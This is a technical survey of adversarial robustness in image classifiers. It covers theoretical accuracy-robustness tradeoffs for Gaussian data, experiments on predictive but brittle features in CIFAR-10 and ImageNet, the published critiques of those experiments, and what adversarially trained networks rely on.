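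The matrix Σ⁻¹ makes the classifier measure changes in standard deviations. A shift of 0.1 is one standard deviation in a direction where the standard deviation is 0.1, but a tenth of one where it is 1. Both shifts use the same amount of the attacker's ℓ2 budget, so the attacker gains most by moving the input in directions where the data vary little. These directions can be very useful on clean data, because even a small difference between the class centres stands out when there is little variation around them.

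Ilyas and colleagues calculate how much an attacker can raise the loss of the standard solution. Their attacker has no fixed budget but pays a price C for the size of the change. If the variances along the main axes of the cloud are σ₁, …, σ_d, and C is larger than 1/σᵢ for each of them, then

extra loss = Σᵢ (1 + 1/(Cσᵢ − 1))² − d

For a given total variance, the extra loss is smallest when all the variances are equal, because the data's geometry then matches the attacker's. With two axes and C = 4, the extra loss is 1.56 for variances of 1 and 1, and 3.44 for variances of 1.5 and 0.5.

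Robust training changes the geometry that the learner uses. It still finds the true centres, but it replaces the covariance matrix with a blend of Σ and the identity matrix I, which represents equal variance in every direction:

Σ_robust = ½Σ + (1/λ)I + √( (1/λ)Σ + ¼Σ² )

The number 1/λ grows with the budget. For a tiny budget it is close to zero, so Σ is almost unchanged. Suppose that two directions have variances of 1 and 0.01 and that 1/λ is 0.1. Robust training treats the variances as 1.19 and 0.137. If the class centres are equally far apart in both directions, the standard classifier gives the low-variance direction 100 times as much weight as the high-variance one, and the robust classifier gives it about 9 times as much. Since the standard weights are the best possible for clean data, this change lowers clean accuracy.

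This convincingly explains why useful directions can be brittle, but it measures likelihood rather than accuracy. The attacker in this model makes an example look improbable for its own class, which isn't quite the same as moving it across the decision boundary. The formula for Σ_robust also holds only up to a certain attack budget. Ilyas and colleagues derive it for a slightly simplified attacker, and this approximation becomes very accurate as the number of dimensions grows.

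They also give a two-feature example in which the conflict disappears. Many boundaries classify every example correctly, and one of them is also perfectly robust. That boundary ignores the second feature, x₂, which is predictive but brittle. Standard training doesn't find it, because a standard loss keeps falling as the classifier becomes more confident, and using x₂ adds confidence. The learned boundary is therefore accurate but easy to attack. Robust training does find the perfectly accurate and robust boundary. The example shows that a standard network can rely on brittle features, and fail under attack, even in a task with no tradeoff.

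### Exact frontiers for Gaussian data

For Gaussian classes, theorists have found the exact classifier with the highest robust accuracy. Comparing it with the Bayes classifier shows when clean accuracy and robustness conflict.

Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, start with two round clouds, which have the same variance in every direction, and an ℓ2 attacker. Let π be the share of examples in the positive class. With the variance scaled to 1 and ε smaller than ‖μ‖, the length of μ, the most robust classifier is

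sign( xᵀμ · (1 − ε/‖μ‖) − q/2 ), where q = ln((1 − π)/π)

Setting ε to zero gives the Bayes classifier. If the classes are equally common, q is zero and the two classifiers are identical. The attacker still causes errors, but no classifier does better on either measure, so there is no tradeoff.

When the classes are unequal in size, maximising robust accuracy requires moving the boundary. Dobriban and colleagues plot the case where ‖μ‖ is 1, the positive class has 20% of the examples and ε is 0.5. Their formula gives the Bayes classifier 88.8% clean and 79.2% robust accuracy, and the most robust classifier 86.3% and 81.4%. Under attack, the Bayes classifier is slightly less accurate than always predicting the common class, which is right 80% of the time. The most robust classifier gains its advantage largely by assigning more of the rare class to the common one. On clean data, it recognises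 only 35% of rare examples, compared with 62% for the Bayes classifier.

This result also covers every classifier. The proof uses the fact that, among all regions with a given probability under a Gaussian distribution, a half-space (everything on one side of a flat boundary) gains the least probability when it expands by ε in every direction. For each class, robust error is the probability of the wrongly labelled region after this expansion. Replacing that region with a half-space of equal probability leaves the clean error unchanged and can't raise the robust error. Dobriban and colleagues then show that the half-spaces for the two classes overlap or meet, so they can be trimmed to share one flat boundary. So for any classifier, there is a linear classifier whose clean and robust errors are no higher.

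Adding a third class can also create a conflict. In one example, three classes lie in a row and hold 35%, 30% and 35% of the data. A classifier that never chooses the middle class can be more robust than the Bayes classifier, because attacks can push examples from the middle class across a boundary on either side.

Unequal class sizes can't explain the loss on CIFAR-10, where every class has the same number of images. Differences in variance are a more plausible cause. For two Gaussian classes with a general covariance matrix, *The Interplay between Distribution Parameters and the Accuracy-Robustness Tradeoff in Classification* (2021) gives Σ⁻¹μ as the weights that are best for clean accuracy and notes that the most robust classifier is linear too. For equally common classes and an ℓ2 attacker, its weights are

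(Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

where τ is zero without an attacker and increases with the budget. This is again a blend of the data's covariance with the identity matrix, now derived for error rates.

The effect can be large even with only two features. Suppose the first has class means of ±1.5 and a variance of 1, and the second has class means of ±0.2 and a variance of 0.01. The second feature predicts better on clean data because its means are 2 standard deviations from zero, compared with 1.5 for the first. The Bayes classifier has 99.4% clean accuracy but only 6.5% robust accuracy at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The most robust classifier has 94.3% clean accuracy and 85.1% robust accuracy.

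In *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, Kumano (2026) proves exactly when this loss vanishes. The theorem covers a simplified transformer, the network design behind current language models. The network receives labelled examples of a new task and an unlabelled input, and must classify that input without changing its weights. Every task uses the same pair of Gaussian clouds, rotated at random. Kumano assumes that the clouds are equally common, that the attacker's ℓ2 budget is smaller than ‖μ‖ and that the network has enough layers.

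With unlimited tasks and unlimited examples per task, adversarial training gives the network the highest possible robust accuracy. Its clean accuracy equals that of the Bayes classifier only if the budget is zero or r = 1. Here r is the number of different variances among the directions in which the class centres differ. In the two-feature example, r is 2, because both features help to predict the label and their variances differ. If the variances were equal, or if the second feature had the same mean in both classes, r would be 1 and robust training would cost nothing. When r is 2 or more, the clean error exceeds the Bayes error by

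Φ( −μᵀh / √(hᵀΣh) ) − Φ( −√(μᵀΣ⁻¹μ) ), with h = (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. Nothing in this formula depends on the transformer. The network loses clean accuracy because it has learned the most robust classifier for the data, and that classifier differs from the Bayes classifier. Kumano also proves the converse. When r is 2 or more and the budget isn't zero, standard training never reaches the highest possible robust accuracy, even with unlimited data.

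Equal variances remove the conflict only because the attacker has an ℓ2 budget. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, Dobriban and colleagues find that the most robust linear classifier shrinks every feature's mean toward zero by ε and drops any feature whose mean is smaller than ε in size. This changes the relative weights unless all the means are equal in size. In the Tsipras task, the weak features have the same mean and noise level as one another, but x₁ is much stronger, so they lose weight relative to it.

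Accuracy and robustness conflict under even weaker conditions when the task is to predict a number. *Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) studies outputs of the form y = xᵀθ₀ plus random noise, where the features in x are independent and have variance 1. The best coefficients for clean data are the true ones, θ₀. An ℓ2 attacker can shift a prediction by ε times the length of the coefficient vector, so the most robust linear predictor multiplies all the true coefficients by the same factor below 1.

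Javanmard and colleagues plot a case in which the signal and the noise are equally strong and ε is 0.5. By their formulas, the factor is about 0.52. Multiplying the true coefficients by this factor raises the mean squared error on clean data by 23% and lowers it under attack by 14%. No feature here is more brittle than any other. In classification, shrinking all the weights equally would leave every label the same, at least when the boundary passes through the origin, but in regression it changes every prediction. The calculation assumes unlimited data and compares only linear predictors, so it doesn't rule out a nonlinear predictor with a better tradeoff.

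### What photographs would have to be like

These theorems prove that accuracy and robustness unavoidably conflict in some tasks. Nobody can write down the probability distribution of photographs, so nobody can check directly whether classifying them is such a task, but the Tsipras proof shows which properties of the data would matter.

For the same conflict to arise in photographs, they would have to contain patterns that predict the label and that an attacker can reverse within the budget. This is plausible because a photograph has thousands of values that could each carry a little information. Tsipras and colleagues found something similar in linear classifiers trained to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Using more of the weakly predictive pixels raised clean accuracy and lowered robustness.

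The robust features would also have to be insufficient on their own. If p were 1 in the Tsipras task, x₁ alone would give perfect clean and adversarial accuracy, and the weak features would be unnecessary. The conflict arises only if robust features are misleading or missing in some examples. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training raised the clean error of Mądry and colleagues' wide network by about 8 points. For this mechanism to explain the whole increase, about 8% of the images would need labels that can be predicted only from brittle patterns.

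People are an obvious counterexample to an unavoidable tradeoff, since they recognise objects well and ignore tiny changes to pixels. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people score lower than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks use brittle patterns that people ignore. They also say that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may depend on brittle features and lose accuracy when training stops them from using those features. The first reply supports an unavoidable tradeoff only for the accuracy networks have beyond what people can achieve with robust features. The second describes a limit of current networks, as does the example in which standard training misses the perfect boundary.

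A third requirement is that no classifier can detect the attack's changes. The Tsipras task meets it because the attacker gives the weak features exactly the distribution they have in the other class. An attack on a photograph only has to fool one particular network, and a better network might still classify the image correctly, so the success of attacks on standard networks is weak evidence that photographs meet this requirement. The 2021 critique of RobustBench found that simple detectors spot nearly all images altered by AutoAttack at 8/255, which suggests that those images don't look like natural members of another class. This evidence isn't conclusive either, because AutoAttack isn't designed to avoid detection.

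If any two possible images with different labels were more than 2ε apart, a classifier could be perfectly accurate and perfectly robust, because no perturbed image could be within ε of both classes. Dobriban and colleagues point out that Gaussian classes don't meet this condition, since their tails overlap.

But a finite collection of images can't establish that the condition holds, so large gaps between the photographs in a dataset don't rule out a conflict of this kind. In the Tsipras task, two examples with opposite labels almost always differ by more than 5 in at least one of their 10,000 weak features, far more than twice the budget of 0.06. A dataset of 60,000 such examples would look completely separated, and a classifier that memorised it could be robust on every example in it. On new examples from the same task, no classifier could exceed 95% robust accuracy.

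## Whether real images contain predictive but brittle features

In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues altered training data to test whether photographs contain the kind of brittle patterns that cause the conflict in the Tsipras task. In their most telling experiment, every training image had a wrong label, and the only thing in the image that matched the label was a perturbation too small to notice. Networks trained on these images still classified many ordinary photographs correctly.

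### Useful and robust features

Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function f that turns an input into a single number. For example, f could measure how furry the object in a photograph looks. They rescale each feature to have mean zero and variance 1, so that different features are comparable. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, a feature is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if

E[ y · f(x) ] ≥ ρ

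This average is high when the feature tends to be positive for one class and negative for the other. A useful feature is also γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still predicts the label after an attacker has chosen the worst allowed perturbation for each input:

E[ min over allowed δ of y · f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

A feature's usefulness is its average product with the label. A useful, non-robust feature predicts the label on clean data, but an attack can push its usefulness below zero. The Tsipras task has both robust and non-robust features. An attacker with a budget of 0.06 can lower the usefulness of the strong feature x₁ only from 0.9 to 0.84, but can lower that of the rescaled average of the 10,000 weak features from 0.95 to −0.95.

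The definition also counts some features whose predictive part isn't brittle. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, points out that mixing a robust, useful feature with a brittle, useless one gives a feature that meets the definition. Suppose one quantity always equals the label and no attacker can change it, while another is unrelated to the label but an attacker can shift it by 3. If both have variance 1, their rescaled sum has a usefulness of 0.71 on clean data, all of it from the first quantity, and −1.41 under attack.

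Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, goes further and calls the definition vacuous, because it implies that every dataset has non-robust features. For any robust feature, another function has the same values on all natural data but changes sharply near those data points. Both comments appeared in the online journal Distill, with replies from the original researchers. In *Discussion and Author Responses* (2019), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues accept Goh's point about the definition, so the case for brittle features depends on their experiments. They argue that these experiments rule out the mixtures Goh describes.

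### Rebuilding images from a network's features

Ilyas and colleagues first tried to make a version of CIFAR-10 that contains only robust features. They built it as follows:

1. Train a network adversarially, with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. Its last layer is a linear classifier that receives a list of numbers for each image, so these numbers are the features the network uses.
2. Take a training image x with label y, and pick another training image at random, whatever its label.
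3. Adjust the pixels of the random image in 1,000 steps, so that the network's list of numbers for it comes as close as possible to the list for x.
4. Save the adjusted image with the label y.

The random starting images are meant to ensure that the adjusted images predict their labels only through features that the robust network uses. Any feature that the network ignores should stay roughly as it was in the starting image, where it had nothing to do with y.

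The non-robust set comes from the same procedure with a standard network in step 1. Its images mostly still look like the random starting images, so to a person most of the labels seem wrong. Ilyas and colleagues then trained new networks on each set and tested them on the original CIFAR-10 test images, using PGD to measure robust accuracy:

| Training | Clean | Robust, ℓ2 0.25 | Robust, ℓ2 0.5 |
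|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, original images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard, robust set | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard, non-robust set | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

Standard training on the robust set gives a network some robustness, even though such training doesn't optimize for it. The same training on the non-robust set gives high clean accuracy but no robustness. Networks with a different design from the original gave the same results, so the images don't simply encode one network's weights. However, the non-robust result does depend on the starting point. Starting the procedure from random noise instead of photographs lowered clean accuracy to 45.60% for the non-robust set, but only to 84.10% for the robust set.

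### Training on wrong labels

The relabelled sets are a more direct test, because each image changes by no more than a small budget:

1. Take a training image and choose a target label t.
2. Perturb the image with 100 steps of PGD so that a standard network classifies it as t. The ℓ2 budget is 0.5 for CIFAR-10.
3. Save the perturbed image with the label t.

In one version, t is random. In the other, t is always the next class in the list, so every cat has the label "deer" and every deer has the label "dog". The perturbed images look almost the same as the originals. Ilyas and colleagues made both versions for CIFAR-10 and for Restricted ImageNet, the reduced ImageNet of Tsipras and colleagues, which has nine broad classes. They trained new networks on these sets and tested them on untouched images with the correct labels:

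| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random relabelling | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Fixed relabelling | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The Restricted ImageNet scores are harder to interpret, because dogs account for 118 of its 203 original categories. Unless the test set was rebalanced, the scores depend mostly on how well the networks recognise dogs.

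Fixed relabelling is the harder test because the visible content of the training images is misleading. Every image that looks like a cat is labelled "deer", so a network could fit the whole training set from visible content alone, but it would then get almost every ordinary test image wrong. With random relabelling, the visible content is unrelated to the label, so the perturbation is the only useful pattern. Fixed relabelling shows whether a network learns brittle patterns even when it could use robust ones instead.

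On CIFAR-10, the network trained with fixed relabelling gave 43.7% of test images their correct label and only 16.2% the shifted label, such as "deer" for a cat, so it relied on the brittle patterns more often than on the visible content. This result also answers Goh's objection about mixed features. An attack on such a mixture would change only its useless part, and the useful part would still match the original class, so a network that learned the mixture would give test images the shifted label.

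Ilyas and colleagues repeated the procedure with perturbations computed on an adversarially trained network. These small changes rarely flip that network's predictions. The new network labeled only 5.8% of test images correctly and gave 65.5% the shifted label. For the procedure to work, the perturbation therefore has to exploit features that a standard network uses.

The results also hold on CIFAR-10.1, a newer test set collected to resemble the original. Accuracy there was 55% with random relabelling and 44% with fixed relabelling, so the networks had not just learned quirks of the original test images.

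### Why attacks transfer between networks

Brittle features offer a simple explanation of why adversarial examples made for one network often fool others. If a pattern predicts the label, separately trained networks are likely to learn it, and a perturbation that reverses the pattern will fool all of them.

Ilyas and colleagues tested this with five network designs. They trained each design on the fixed relabelling set, whose perturbations came from a ResNet-50, and measured its accuracy on ordinary images. They also measured how often attacks on the ResNet-50 fooled a normally trained network of the same design. The attacks most often fooled the designs that had learned most from the perturbations. This is what the explanation predicts, though five designs is a small sample.

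### Robust features can leak into the perturbations

A small perturbation can't reverse a robust feature, but it can shift one slightly, and a network might learn from that shift. Suppose a feature is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, and an attacker can move it by 0.1 toward the assigned label. With random labels, the average product of the feature and the assigned label is zero before the attack and 0.1 afterwards. A network could learn the feature's correct meaning from this weak correlation, without using any brittle pattern. If every cat is labeled "dog" and every dog "cat", the average product is −1 before the attack and −0.9 afterwards, so a network that learned from the feature would still confuse cats with dogs.

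Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, measured this effect with ten linear features taken from a robust linear classifier. Because the features are linear, Goh could calculate exactly how robust they are to ℓ2 perturbations of up to 0.25. A linear classifier that used only these features reached 23.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10 when trained on the random relabelling set, but only 6.81% when trained on the fixed relabelling set, which is below the 10% expected from guessing.

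Some of the 63.3% accuracy from random relabelling therefore comes from robust features, and nonlinear features might leak more than Goh's linear ones. The 43.7% accuracy from fixed relabelling doesn't have this problem. Engstrom and colleagues reply that they designed the fixed version partly to control for such leakage, and Goh agrees that brittle features plausibly explain most of the fixed version's accuracy.

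### Is the new network just copying the old one?

A standard network computed the perturbations, so the training set contains information about that network. *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) argues that the experiment is a form of distillation, in which a new network learns to imitate an existing one from its outputs.

To show that imitation can work without perturbations, Wallace briefly trained a CIFAR-10 network, to 63.1% test accuracy, and used it to relabel the training images. Wallace then kept only the 18,768 images it had labelled wrongly. A new network trained on these images, with their wrong labels, reached 49.7% accuracy on the correctly labelled test set. In another example, a network trained on handwritten digits assigned digit labels to pictures of clothing. A new network trained only on those pictures, with those labels, classified 91.04% of real digits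 correctly.

Engstrom and colleagues reply that the new network copies the old network's features. If a network that crudely associates green backgrounds with frogs labels a horse on green grass "frog", a new network trained on that label can learn the same association. This helps on the test set only because green backgrounds are in fact correlated with frogs. Similarly, copying a network's brittle features could produce correct labels for unaltered photographs only if those features predicted the labels there.

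This reply seems right for the fixed relabelling set. Its labels follow a rule that doesn't depend on the network, so all the information about the network is in the perturbations. The evidence for brittle features comes from the combination of wrong labels, small perturbations and misleading visible content, since Wallace shows that correct generalisation from wrong labels isn't evidence by itself.

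### Perturbations that contain no useful features

Nakkiran showed that an attack can also succeed without using predictive features. The method needs the network under attack, f, and ten other networks of the same design, trained from different random starting weights. Ordinary targeted PGD lowers the loss of f on the target label t. Nakkiran's attack lowers a sum instead:

L(f, x + δ, t) + average over the ten networks of L(fᵢ, x + δ, y)

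The second term keeps the ten other networks confident in the correct label y. If a pattern predicts the label well enough for all the networks to learn it, changing that pattern would raise the second term, so the attack tends not to change it.

At an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, this attack made f output the target label for 98.6% of images, almost as many as ordinary PGD (99.6%). When Nakkiran tested the perturbed images on a newly trained network, only 0.8% of the new attack's images produced the target label, compared with 52.1% for PGD. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed relabelling experiment with both attacks:

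| Perturbations | Correct label on test images | Shifted label on test images |
|---|---|---|
| PGD, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| PGD, ℓ2 2.5 | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| Nakkiran's attack, ℓ2 2.5 | 2.8% | 70.8% |

A new network learns nothing about the correct labels from perturbations that don't transfer. Nakkiran calls these perturbations bugs, meaning flaws in one network that don't reflect any pattern in the data. In the PGD rows with the ℓ∞ budget, the new network classified images by their visible content more often than by the brittle patterns, the reverse of the original result. How much a network relies on brittle patterns evidently depends on how researchers make the perturbations.

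Networks can be vulnerable to adversarial perturbations even when the data contain no brittle features. Nakkiran constructed a task with all-black and all-white images, a little pixel noise and wrong labels on 10% of examples. A simple linear classifier for this task can withstand very large perturbations. Nakkiran also trained a ResNet-18 until it fitted 99.9% of the 10,000 training examples, including those with wrong labels. A perturbation of only 0.01 per pixel then changed its prediction on almost every test image. Stopping after one pass through the data gave a robust network, so the cause in this case was overfitting to the wrong labels.

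Engstrom and colleagues accept both results. They say they meant to claim only that some adversarial examples come from useful features, and that removing the bugs would therefore not make networks robust. They add that Nakkiran's perturbations fit their account of transfer, because the perturbations don't transfer to other networks and a new network trained on them learns nothing useful.

Removing a predictive but brittle feature can lower clean accuracy, unless other features supply the same information. Bugs don't help to classify ordinary images, so removing them doesn't lower clean accuracy.

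### Brittle features under other kinds of training

Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argue that a truly useful feature should help under many training methods, not just when a network learns to predict labels. They tested three methods that don't use labels. Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar representations to altered copies of the same image. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches, and diffusion training trains it to remove added noise.

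They trained networks with each method on robust and non-robust versions of CIFAR-10. They then trained a linear classifier on each network's internal representation, tested it on ordinary images, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same method reached with the original training images. Across all methods, including ordinary training with labels, the lowest ratio was 0.791 for the robust set and 0.307 for the non-robust set. On Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 classes, the ratio for the non-robust set was 0.645 with ordinary training and 0.141 with diffusion training.

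The same thing happened when Li and colleagues extracted brittle features from networks trained without labels. Using features from a contrastive network, a new contrastive network reached 60.02% accuracy, but a network trained with labels reached only 18.71%. Attacks also transferred poorly between networks trained by different methods, though they transferred well between networks of different designs that were all trained with labels. Li and colleagues conclude that brittle features are shortcuts specific to one kind of training.

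The difference depends on the attack. Attacks on the contrastive training loss lowered classification accuracy only from 78.51% to 70.31%. A simplified attack that pushed an image's representation away from its original position lowered it to 33.20%, and a direct attack on the classification loss lowered it to 0.78%.

These results narrow the sense in which brittle features are "useful", but they don't undermine the role of those features in the tradeoff. Clean accuracy counts correct labels, so a pattern that predicts labels raises it even if the pattern doesn't help fill in a hidden patch. The test also puts brittle features at a disadvantage, because images in the non-robust set mostly show their random starting image, which is unrelated to the label. A network trained without labels will probably represent the visible object rather than a faint pattern. Its low score may therefore reflect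 what the training method ignores, even if the pattern predicts the label well.

### The robust set under stronger attacks

The claim that standard training on the robust set produces robust networks has held up less well. Tsilivis, Su and Kempe (2022), in *Can we achieve robustness from data alone?*, built a robust set from a network adversarially trained against ℓ∞ attacks and trained four network designs on it. At a budget of 8/255, a small convolutional network kept 52.91% accuracy under 20-step PGD but 0.00% under AutoAttack, and the best of the four designs kept only 0.40% under AutoAttack. Halving the budget to 4/255 raised the best AutoAttack result to only 3.92%.

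The cause was the vanishing cross-entropy gradient that makes PGD fail on overconfident networks. AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack left the small network with 52.18% accuracy, but its targeted attack, which uses a different loss, reduced accuracy to 0.00%. Tsilivis and colleagues found the same weakness in datasets they had optimised directly for robustness with their own algorithm.

Li and colleagues object that these networks were trained without the usual random flips and crops. When they added flips and crops to training on a robust set built for ℓ2 attacks, accuracy under AutoAttack at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 rose from 8.24% to 19.49%. This is close to the 21.85% that Ilyas and colleagues measured with PGD, so some of the original robustness is real. But 19.49% is still far below the 70.90% from adversarial training. Very little of the robustness carries over to other training methods.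 A network trained with contrastive learning on a robust set kept 0.23% accuracy under AutoAttack at 4/255.

The relabelling experiments measure accuracy on clean images, which doesn't depend on the strength of an attack, so the weakness of the robust set doesn't affect them. But that weakness does mean nobody has shown how to completely remove brittle features from a dataset.

### Separating brittle features from bugs

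Crawford and colleagues repeated the main experiments in 2026 and measured how often attacks rely on brittle features and how often on bugs. Their networks reached 62.0% accuracy with random relabelling and 33.4% with fixed relabelling, compared with 63.3% and 43.7% in the original experiments. With perturbations made by Nakkiran's method, accuracy fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, about the level of guessing.

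To classify an adversarial example, they train four more networks in the same way as the network under attack, starting from different random weights, and average their outputs. They then compare this average for the original image with the average for the perturbed one:

score = JS(original, perturbed) / typical JS between clean images of the two classes

JS is the Jensen–Shannon distance, which measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. The two classes are the image's true class and the one the attack produces. A score near 1 means that the perturbation changes the four networks' output probabilities about as much as those probabilities differ between real images of the two classes, so it has probably altered a feature that all four use. A score near 0 means that the perturbation affects only the network under attack, which suggests a bug.

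Crawford and colleagues checked this interpretation by applying random flips, crops, small rotations and colour changes to adversarial examples. Examples from ordinary PGD kept the attacker's label 95.1% of the time. Among examples made not to transfer, 85.7% returned to the correct label. Adversarial examples that rely on features able to survive the alterations used in training should keep the attacker's label, as most of the ordinary PGD examples did.

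They measured the scores for CIFAR-10 networks trained in four ways. One, sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), looks for weights at which the loss stays low even if the weights change slightly. The table includes only successful attacks, made with 100 steps of targeted PGD. The last three columns give the share of those attacks with a score below each cutoff, so higher figures mean more bugs.

| Training | ℓ∞ budget | Robust accuracy | Below 0.01 | Below 0.05 | Below 0.10 |
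|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 1/255 | 66.5% | 23.1% | 51.4% | 64.3% |
| Standard | 3/255 | 3.7% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 39.6% |
| Standard | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.3% | 10.4% | 14.5% |
| Standard | 8/255 | 0.7% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Adversarial | 5/255 | 78.8% | 9.0% | 29.8% | 42.8% |
| Adversarial | 8/255 | 61.6% | 9.0% | 26.1% | 36.6% |
| Adversarial | 16/255 | 14.2% | 7.5% | 18.1% | 24.5% |
| Adversarial | 32/255 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 2.3% | 3.5% |
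| SAM | 1/255 | 79.1% | 0.5% | 9.2% | 27.8% |
| SAM | 3/255 | 7.5% | 0.5% | 8.0% | 16.2% |
| SAM | 5/255 | 0.7% | 0.1% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| SAM | 8/255 | 0.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Standard, robust set | 3/255 | 42.2% | 8.3% | 27.8% | 40.3% |
| Standard, robust set | 5/255 | 9.3% | 7.7% | 22.6% | 30.9% |
| Standard, robust set | 8/255 | 2.0% | 1.6% | 6.4% | 9.6% |

Against a standard network, bugs are common at the smallest budget and almost absent at 8/255. The exact share depends on the cutoff, and at 1/255 it could be anywhere from 23% to 64%. Crawford and colleagues think that adversarial examples lie on a continuum between the two kinds. On SVHN, a dataset of house numbers, the share of scores below 0.10 for a standard network also falls, from 34.7% at 3/255 to 1.2% at 16/255.

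These shares cover only the perturbations that PGD finds. PGD produces almost no bugs at 8/255, yet for nearly every image, Nakkiran found perturbations within that budget that fooled the network and hardly ever transferred to other networks. With a large budget, PGD keeps lowering the loss after the label has changed, which may push it towards the features that all the networks share.

SAM makes bugs much rarer but seems to leave the shared features as brittle as before. The average ℓ∞ perturbation needed to alter these features is about 3/255 for both standard and SAM networks, compared with about 13/255 for adversarially trained networks. Adversarial training therefore seems to change the features as well as remove bugs.

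Crawford and colleagues also used the score to investigate why the robust set protects so poorly. At 8/255, the network trained on it kept 2.0% accuracy, compared with 61.6% for adversarial training. Li and colleagues had taken this kind of gap as evidence that robust features alone aren't enough and that the model has some further weakness. Bugs don't appear to be the main weakness, because only 9.6% of successful attacks on this network at 8/255 had scores below 0.10, so most altered features that similar networks share.

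Crawford and colleagues conclude that the network had learned brittle features again. As evidence, they used the network to build another dataset with the same image-matching procedure, and the new images mostly looked like their random starting images, as happens with a standard network. They suggest that a robust feature can be made up of many useful brittle patterns, so an image that reproduces the robust feature also contains those patterns, and standard training can use them. The scores fit this explanation well, but the second dataset is weaker evidence because it depends on how the images look.

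### How much accuracy depends on brittle features

CIFAR-10 images contain predictive but brittle features. In the three sets of fixed relabelling experiments, networks that learned from such features classified between 24% and 44% of ordinary test images correctly, even though the visible content of their training images pointed to the wrong class. Training on the non-robust set gave 87.7% accuracy, but without a comparable control for leakage. Brittle features alone can therefore produce much of a high test score.

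These figures don't measure how much of a normal network's accuracy depends on brittle features. A network trained on altered images may use brittle patterns that a normal network hardly relies on, and an attack may make those patterns stronger than they are in natural photographs. Many images must also be classifiable with either kind of feature, because training on the robust set gave 85.4% accuracy and training on the non-robust set gave 87.7%, which add up to far more than 100%.

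The accuracy that standard networks lose under attack doesn't show how much of their accuracy depends on brittle features either, because an attack reverses those features instead of removing them. In the Tsipras task, reversing the weak features lowers the Bayes classifier's accuracy by 99 points. Setting them all to zero would lower it by only about 5, because the classifier would then follow x₁. So only about 5 points of its accuracy depend on the brittle features.

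To measure the share for a real network, researchers would have to remove brittle features in a similar way, replacing those of each test image with those of a randomly chosen image while keeping the robust features unchanged. They would then record how far the accuracy of an ordinary, already trained network falls. They would also need to check that a classifier trained only on brittle features does no better than chance on the new images, and that the new images don't lower the network's accuracy just by looking unnatural. The robust set was an attempt to separate the features this way, but the results of Crawford and colleagues suggest that brittle features remained.

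Even that measurement would not give the unavoidable loss of clean accuracy, because a network may use brittle features where robust ones would work equally well. The unavoidable loss is the gap between the best possible clean accuracy and the best that a classifier can reach with robust features alone. Existing results put a rough limit on how much of today's accuracy depends on brittle features. The adversarially trained network of Ilyas and colleagues had 70.90% accuracy under PGD at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. If a stronger attack would not lower that figure much, at least about 71 of the standard network's 95 points are attainable without features that can be reversed within this budget. The other 24 or so points might require brittle features, or a better robust classifier might gain them.

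## What robustly trained models rely on instead

A robust network can't depend on patterns that an attacker can reverse within the budget, so it must classify images by others. To find them, Tsipras and colleagues examined the gradient of the loss with respect to each pixel, which is largest where a small change affects the loss most. In their artificial task, the averaging classifier's score has the same gradient with respect to each of the 10,000 weak features, while the score of the classifier that uses only x₁ has zero gradient with respect to every feature except x₁.

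When input gradients for photographs are plotted as images, those of standard networks look like noise, while those of adversarially trained networks trace the edges of the object. These plots only require rescaling and clipping the values, whereas earlier methods needed more elaborate processing to get a readable picture from a standard network.

Tsipras and colleagues then ran PGD with budgets far larger than those used in training. For CIFAR-10, they raised the ℓ2 budget from 0.314 to 4.7. The larger budget is enough to shift every colour value by about 22 steps out of 255, compared with 1.4 for the smaller one. Attacking a standard network at this budget gives a noisy version of the original image. Attacking a robust network often gives a picture that a person would assign to another class, and blending it with the original gives plausible intermediate pictures. They call the gradient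 experiments exploratory, and the evidence consists of example pictures rather than measurements.

### Rebuilding and generating images

Ilyas and colleagues built their robust and non-robust datasets by feature inversion, which adjusts one image until its representation (the numbers the network's last layer receives) matches a target image's. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations* (2019), Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues found that feature inversion approximately recovers the target image from a robust network but not from a standard one. *Inverting Adversarially Robust Networks for Image Synthesis* (2021) builds on this by training a second network to turn robust representations back into pictures.

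A robust classifier can also produce images without a second network. *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier* (2019) describes a method that changes an image's pixels step by step to raise the score of a chosen class. The same basic method fills in missing regions, sharpens low-resolution images and turns one kind of object into another, although the network learned only to classify.

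A robust network's score for a class therefore rises when an image gains patterns that people associate with that class. To find out how much the network uses each pattern on ordinary images, researchers have to remove patterns or put conflicting ones in the same image.

### Shape and texture

*ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (2018) introduced a test of whether image classifiers rely on shape or texture. Each image combines the outline of one object with the surface of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. A standard ResNet-50 labelled that example an Indian elephant, whereas people mostly classify such images by shape.

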